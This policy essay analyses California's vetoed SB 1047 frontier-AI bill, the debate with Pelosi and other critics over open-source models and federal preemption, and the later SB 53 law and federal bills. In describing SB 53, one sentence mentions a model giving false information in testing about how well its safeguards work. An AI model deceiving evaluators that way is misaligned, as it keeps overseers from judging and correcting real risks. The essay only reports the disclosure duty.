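| $15 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | All the duties of a developer | Reasonable care over its own model, allowing for its use in building another covered model |

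The definition of a "covered model derivative" was untidily drafted. It listed fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so Firm A could have argued that the $2 million version was not a derivative. Lawyers also disagreed about how much computing the definition required. The legal blog Inside Global Tech read it as fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, while the law firm Foley & Lardner read it as fine-tuning with fewer. Foley & Lardner's reading matches the final text.

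Suppose someone uses Firm B's $2 million version to attack a power grid. Firm A would be liable only if the attorney general showed that it had broken a duty, for example by testing carelessly, failing to install appropriate safeguards or releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. Lessig was right about this, and Lofgren's description was wrong.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could perform the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. He overstated the risk but had a point, because testing was only part of the developer's duty and safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip them from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model had dangerous abilities, a jury might decide that the developer was careless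 to publish it at all. The developer could not have protected itself through its licence, since the bill voided any contract that shifted this liability to users.

Lessig replied that other industries also have to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, and Brookings noted that existing negligence law might already have required the same care from AI developers. Both are good reasons for having the duty, but neither shows that it would have left open-source AI unaffected. Lessig went too far in writing that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models, because it banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. Bengio was more candid, saying that for much more advanced open models, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise", and that open source was not always good regardless of the circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that its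 developer could no longer recall, even though people were using it on a massive scale to generate child pornography.

Lofgren and Eshoo made a stronger argument in their letter of 19 August than Lofgren had in her first letter. They wrote that the amended bill would still push developers of highly capable models towards closed development. This is plausible, because a company that has published its model can no longer repair a safeguard or cut off a dangerous user, so it would have found the same duty harder to meet than a company that kept control of its model. Mozilla also still opposed the bill after the amendments. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* quoted Mozilla's worry that AI would become more concentrated in a few large companies, "making AI less safe — not more".

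Gandhi was too quick to call the open-source objection "inaccurate". The bill would have spared nearly everyone who builds on open models, but it could have reduced the supply of the most powerful ones. Its supporters could reasonably answer that a model able to help cause mass casualties should not be freely available. That answer accepts some harm to innovation for the sake of safety, whereas Gandhi and Wiener mostly told Pelosi's side that there would be no such harm.

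### CalCompute

Gandhi and Wiener also said the bill would help small players by creating CalCompute, the public computing cluster. According to Astral Codex Ten, the idea came from Economic Security California Action's side of the campaign and was meant to let academics train useful models without having to ask investors for money. The R Street coalition objected that amendments had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study".

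The coalition was close to the truth, and Gandhi was wrong to tell Pelosi that the bill "creates" a cluster. The final text set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster (CalCompute), estimate its cost, suggest sources of funding, and report to the legislature by January 2026. The consortium would start work only if the legislature paid for it. The text specified that CalCompute should include a publicly owned cloud platform and staff to run it, so it did not leave entirely open whether to build one. But it provided no computers, and a start-up that lost access to an open model in 2025 would have got nothing from it.

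### The experience under SB 53

No major developer appears to have left California or withheld a model from the state because of SB 53, the narrower law that took effect in January 2026. This counts against the broad claim that any state safety law would drive the industry away. It is weak evidence by itself, because companies do not always explain why they hold a product back, and outsiders may not know about a model that was never released.

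Experience under SB 53 is much weaker evidence against the specific objections to SB 1047. SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what a first violation could have cost the developer of a $100 million model under SB 1047. AI News reported that opposition to SB 53 was also more muted. Li, Lofgren and Mozilla had objected most to SB 1047's shutdown duty and to liability for what others did with an open model. SB 53 contains neither, so experience under it cannot show whether SB 1047 would have led companies to stop publishing their best models.

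## Whether California should act before Congress

In her statement, Pelosi pointed to Congress's unfinished work on AI standards, but she also asked California for a "model for the nation", as TechCrunch reported. On 29 August she told KQED that California was "the birthplace of AI" and had the technical knowledge to do the right thing. She objected to SB 1047 but did not say that the state had no role or had to wait for Congress.

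An article opposing the bill in the *Los Angeles Times* (2024) on 8 August argued that oversight belonged at the federal level, where the AI Safety Institute was already working, and that frontier safety needed "massive resources that no state, even California, can muster". OpenAI also called for federal action instead of the bill. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

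The supporters mostly answered this broader position, even when writing to Pelosi. Gandhi told her and the eight House members that if they thought state initiatives were "inappropriate", they should work on a federal law. That was a fair challenge to OpenAI, but Pelosi had not claimed that state initiatives were inappropriate.

### The argument from congressional inaction

Several supporters said they would have preferred federal rules. Bengio agreed with Li on this, and the four professors wrote that such rules would exist "in a perfect world". They argued for a state law because Congress had rarely legislated on technology. Wiener told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi made the same exception and said Congress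 had not passed laws on data privacy, social media or net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally). He said his generation had already lived with the results of inaction on social media and wanted action on AI "before the harms have occurred".

The floppy disk line was an exaggeration. Lofgren's letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, had mentioned the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which her committee wrote. But that law coordinates federal research and does not make companies test their models. Some of the best evidence for the supporters' premise comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) counted 238 state technology laws in 2024 and one federal law, including more than 100 state laws on AI and no federal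 ones.

Wiener then argued that California had repeatedly acted when Congress had not. In *Fortune* (2024) he spoke of filling "the void left by Congressional inaction", and he cited data privacy, social media and net neutrality as examples to Lofgren. Bengio and the professors cited consumer privacy and green energy. These precedents show that a state can regulate an industry before Congress does, but not that SB 1047 would have regulated AI well, which Pelosi doubted.

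Gandhi added that Congress could correct any mistake, since federal preemption would let it pass a law to "override or expand" California's. This is in some tension with the argument about gridlock, because a Congress too divided to pass an AI law would also have found it hard to override a bad state law. The editorial board of the Los Angeles Times, which supported the bill, hoped in *Why California should lead on AI regulation* that a state law would put pressure on Congress to set its own standards.

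Bengio and colleagues gave a legal reason for doubting that federal agencies could regulate AI in California's place. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had overturned Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The professors thought this had weakened agencies and made state laws "indispensable". The ruling made it riskier for Congress to pass a broad AI law and leave the details to an agency, but this was a secondary problem in 2024 because Congress had not passed a frontier safety law for an agency to interpret. The AI Safety Institute, which the bill's opponents preferred, could offer only voluntary guidance.

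Lessig was more worried about the coming election. Donald Trump had promised to remove the protections in Biden's executive order on AI, and Lessig wanted SB 1047 as "a backstop". Trump did revoke the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because SB 1047 had been vetoed, California had no frontier safety law of its own until January 2026.

### Conflicting laws and national reach

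The usual objection to state AI laws is that companies would face a patchwork of conflicting rules. Li called for "uniform" rules in *Fortune*, and the Los Angeles Times editorial board accepted that federal leadership would ideally prevent a patchwork. In August 2024, no other state had a law on frontier models comparable to SB 1047, so the worry was about future laws. State legislators proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025, according to Perault and Ramaswamy.

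The proposals on frontier safety, however, were fairly similar. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in a June 2025 commentary that New York's RAISE Act used the same $100 million training threshold as SB 1047, and argued that insisting on federal law alone would produce worse regulation. Similar laws can still have different deadlines and definitions, but a company with a computing budget of at least $100 million can afford to handle those differences.

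The objection that one state would be making policy for the whole country is harder to answer. Li wrote that "as California goes, so goes the rest of the country", and feared that a bad law would do damage far outside the state. Wiener had unintentionally strengthened this objection by stressing that companies could not escape the bill by moving. A company in Seattle would therefore have had to follow rules made by legislators nobody in Seattle had elected.

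Perault and Ramaswamy made this objection on constitutional grounds. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, impose burdens that clearly exceed the local benefits, or control conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy concluded that congressional inaction does not entitle a state to pass sweeping AI laws. They would let states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the rules for developing models to Congress.

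They were writing about later bills, but the argument also applies to SB 1047, which imposed duties on developers before training began, wherever it took place. A court might have agreed with them, though their main precedent doesn't help them much. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could keep a separate supply for California. An AI developer could hardly afford to train a separate model for one state. But the Court also refused to treat compliance costs alone as enough to strike down a law, and preventing mass casualties is a substantial local benefit.

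Even if Perault and Ramaswamy were right about the law, their division of labour would leave nobody regulating the development of dangerous models until Congress acted. The supporters thought this was a worse risk than California acting first. Whether they were right depends on how soon a catastrophe might happen and how long Congress would take to act.

### Pelosi and net neutrality in 2018

Pelosi had once made much the same argument as SB 1047's supporters. After the Trump administration repealed the federal net neutrality rules, Wiener wrote SB 822 to establish them in California. In July 2018, in her office's *Pelosi Statement on Agreement on California Net Neutrality Bill* (2018), she said state bills like his were "urgently needed" until House Republicans helped Democrats force a vote on a federal one. At a press conference with Wiener in San Francisco on 18 September, she praised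 his "great leadership" and said she hoped the governor would sign the bill, according to her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018). Anna Eshoo, whom she called the "queen of net neutrality" at the same event, signed the congressional letter against SB 1047 six years later.

In their main replies in 2024, the bill's supporters did not mention Pelosi's support for California's action on net neutrality. Wiener cited net neutrality to Lofgren as an area where California had stepped in, but left out Pelosi's support. Gandhi, who was writing to Pelosi herself, and Bengio, Lessig and the other professors also left it out.

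Pelosi's support for SB 822, California's 2018 net neutrality bill, would have been a good answer to anyone who read her opening remarks about Congress as a reason for California to wait. House Democrats already had a federal bill in 2018, and she still wanted the state to go ahead. But this would not have shown that she was inconsistent, because she could support state action in general and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill. The two bills also differ in an important way, since SB 822 restored protections that had recently applied nationwide, whereas no state had tried anything like SB 1047.

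### The request to lead in Congress

After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on emerging technology, urged Pelosi and several of her colleagues to lead on national AI policy, starting with the parts of SB 1047 that they had said they liked. ARI's president, Brad Carson, made the request in a letter, and MacKenzie published an extract in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Carson singled out protection for whistleblowers, because restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept employees from telling federal officials about risks.

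This request was sensible because it asked the bill's opponents for something they already supported. It fitted Pelosi less well than the other recipients. Carson told them that they had endorsed the whistleblower protections in a congressional letter in August, but Pelosi had only cited that letter, not signed it.

### What California passed instead

California acted again before Congress did. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions for trade secrets. Developers must also report when a model gives false information in testing about how well its safeguards work, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law protects whistleblowers and, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Scott Wiener's office, creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Russell, one of the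 four professors who had backed SB 1047, urged Newsom to sign it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage threshold | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
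| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

Wiener described SB 53 as a "transparency bill" at a conference in Washington in February 2026. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption*, he denied that the law let companies assess themselves, saying that experts and the public could now read and judge their protocols. He thought it was too soon to say whether the law had succeeded. Public disclosure can embarrass a careless company, but under SB 1047 the state could also have sought a heavy fine if its carelessness caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

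SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to the "model for the nation" that Pelosi asked for. The New Republic reported in late 2025 that New York had replicated it and that similar bills were moving through the Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois legislatures. Wiener said SB 53 would make a "good national standard", though not necessarily the only one.

### The fight over preemption

Gandhi had reassured Pelosi and her colleagues that Congress could always override California. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to do so without passing safety rules to replace the state's. Their budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) announced that more than 30 Californian legislators from both parties had written to House leaders and the state's congressional delegation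 to object. They said the moratorium would endanger public safety and undermine state sovereignty. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

Senators clearly rejected a blanket ban, but their vote is weaker evidence of their views on frontier safety laws. The moratorium would also have blocked popular state laws, such as those on deepfake pornography, so a senator could vote against it without wanting anything like SB 1047.

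By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again. In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress opposed both that attempt and a planned executive order that would threaten states' federal funding. The New Republic reported that a draft of the order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Trump went ahead with an order that tied state AI laws to broadband funding. Wiener called these efforts "shameful" and said a president could not nullify a state law by executive order.

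Wiener also questioned whether Congress could forbid state laws without replacing them. He told The New Republic that preemption usually comes with a "comprehensive regulatory scheme", though he acknowledged that this was a legal question. In the same interview he called the eight members' letter against SB 1047 "very odd". His complaint about preemption is consistent with what Gandhi had told Pelosi, because Gandhi had invited Congress to pass a law dealing with the same risks as SB 1047, and the moratorium would have left those risks unregulated.

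Pelosi does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53 or on preemption, so it is unclear whether she considered SB 53 the better California law she had called for or would have let Congress override it.

### Federal bills in 2026

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had helped lead the House task force that Pelosi praised, produced a federal proposal in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It also called for audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill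 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. SB 1047 would have required annual audits.

This draft was much closer to the trade that Gandhi had described in 2024, with federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state ones. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections dealt with AI's effect on electricity bills, News From The States (2026) reported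 in *'Dumbfounds us all'*.

Wiener and Gandhi were right to doubt that Congress would act soon. By early December 2026, more than two years after Pelosi's statement, Congress had still not enacted a law on frontier AI safety.

Wiener, who will take over Pelosi's seat in January, now wants Congress to do much of what SB 1047 would have done. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) listed his aims as a strong federal regulator, testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a "kill switch" requirement. For the regulator, he pointed to a bill by Ro Khanna, one of the eight Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. On 3 December he called for "very strong action" in the new Congress (Lotz, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, 2026).

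Wiener opposes broad preemption of state AI laws because he sees the states as laboratories for policy. This goes further than supporters' main argument in 2024, which was that a state law would fill the gap left by Congress. If Congress passes strong rules, he will need a different argument for keeping California's.
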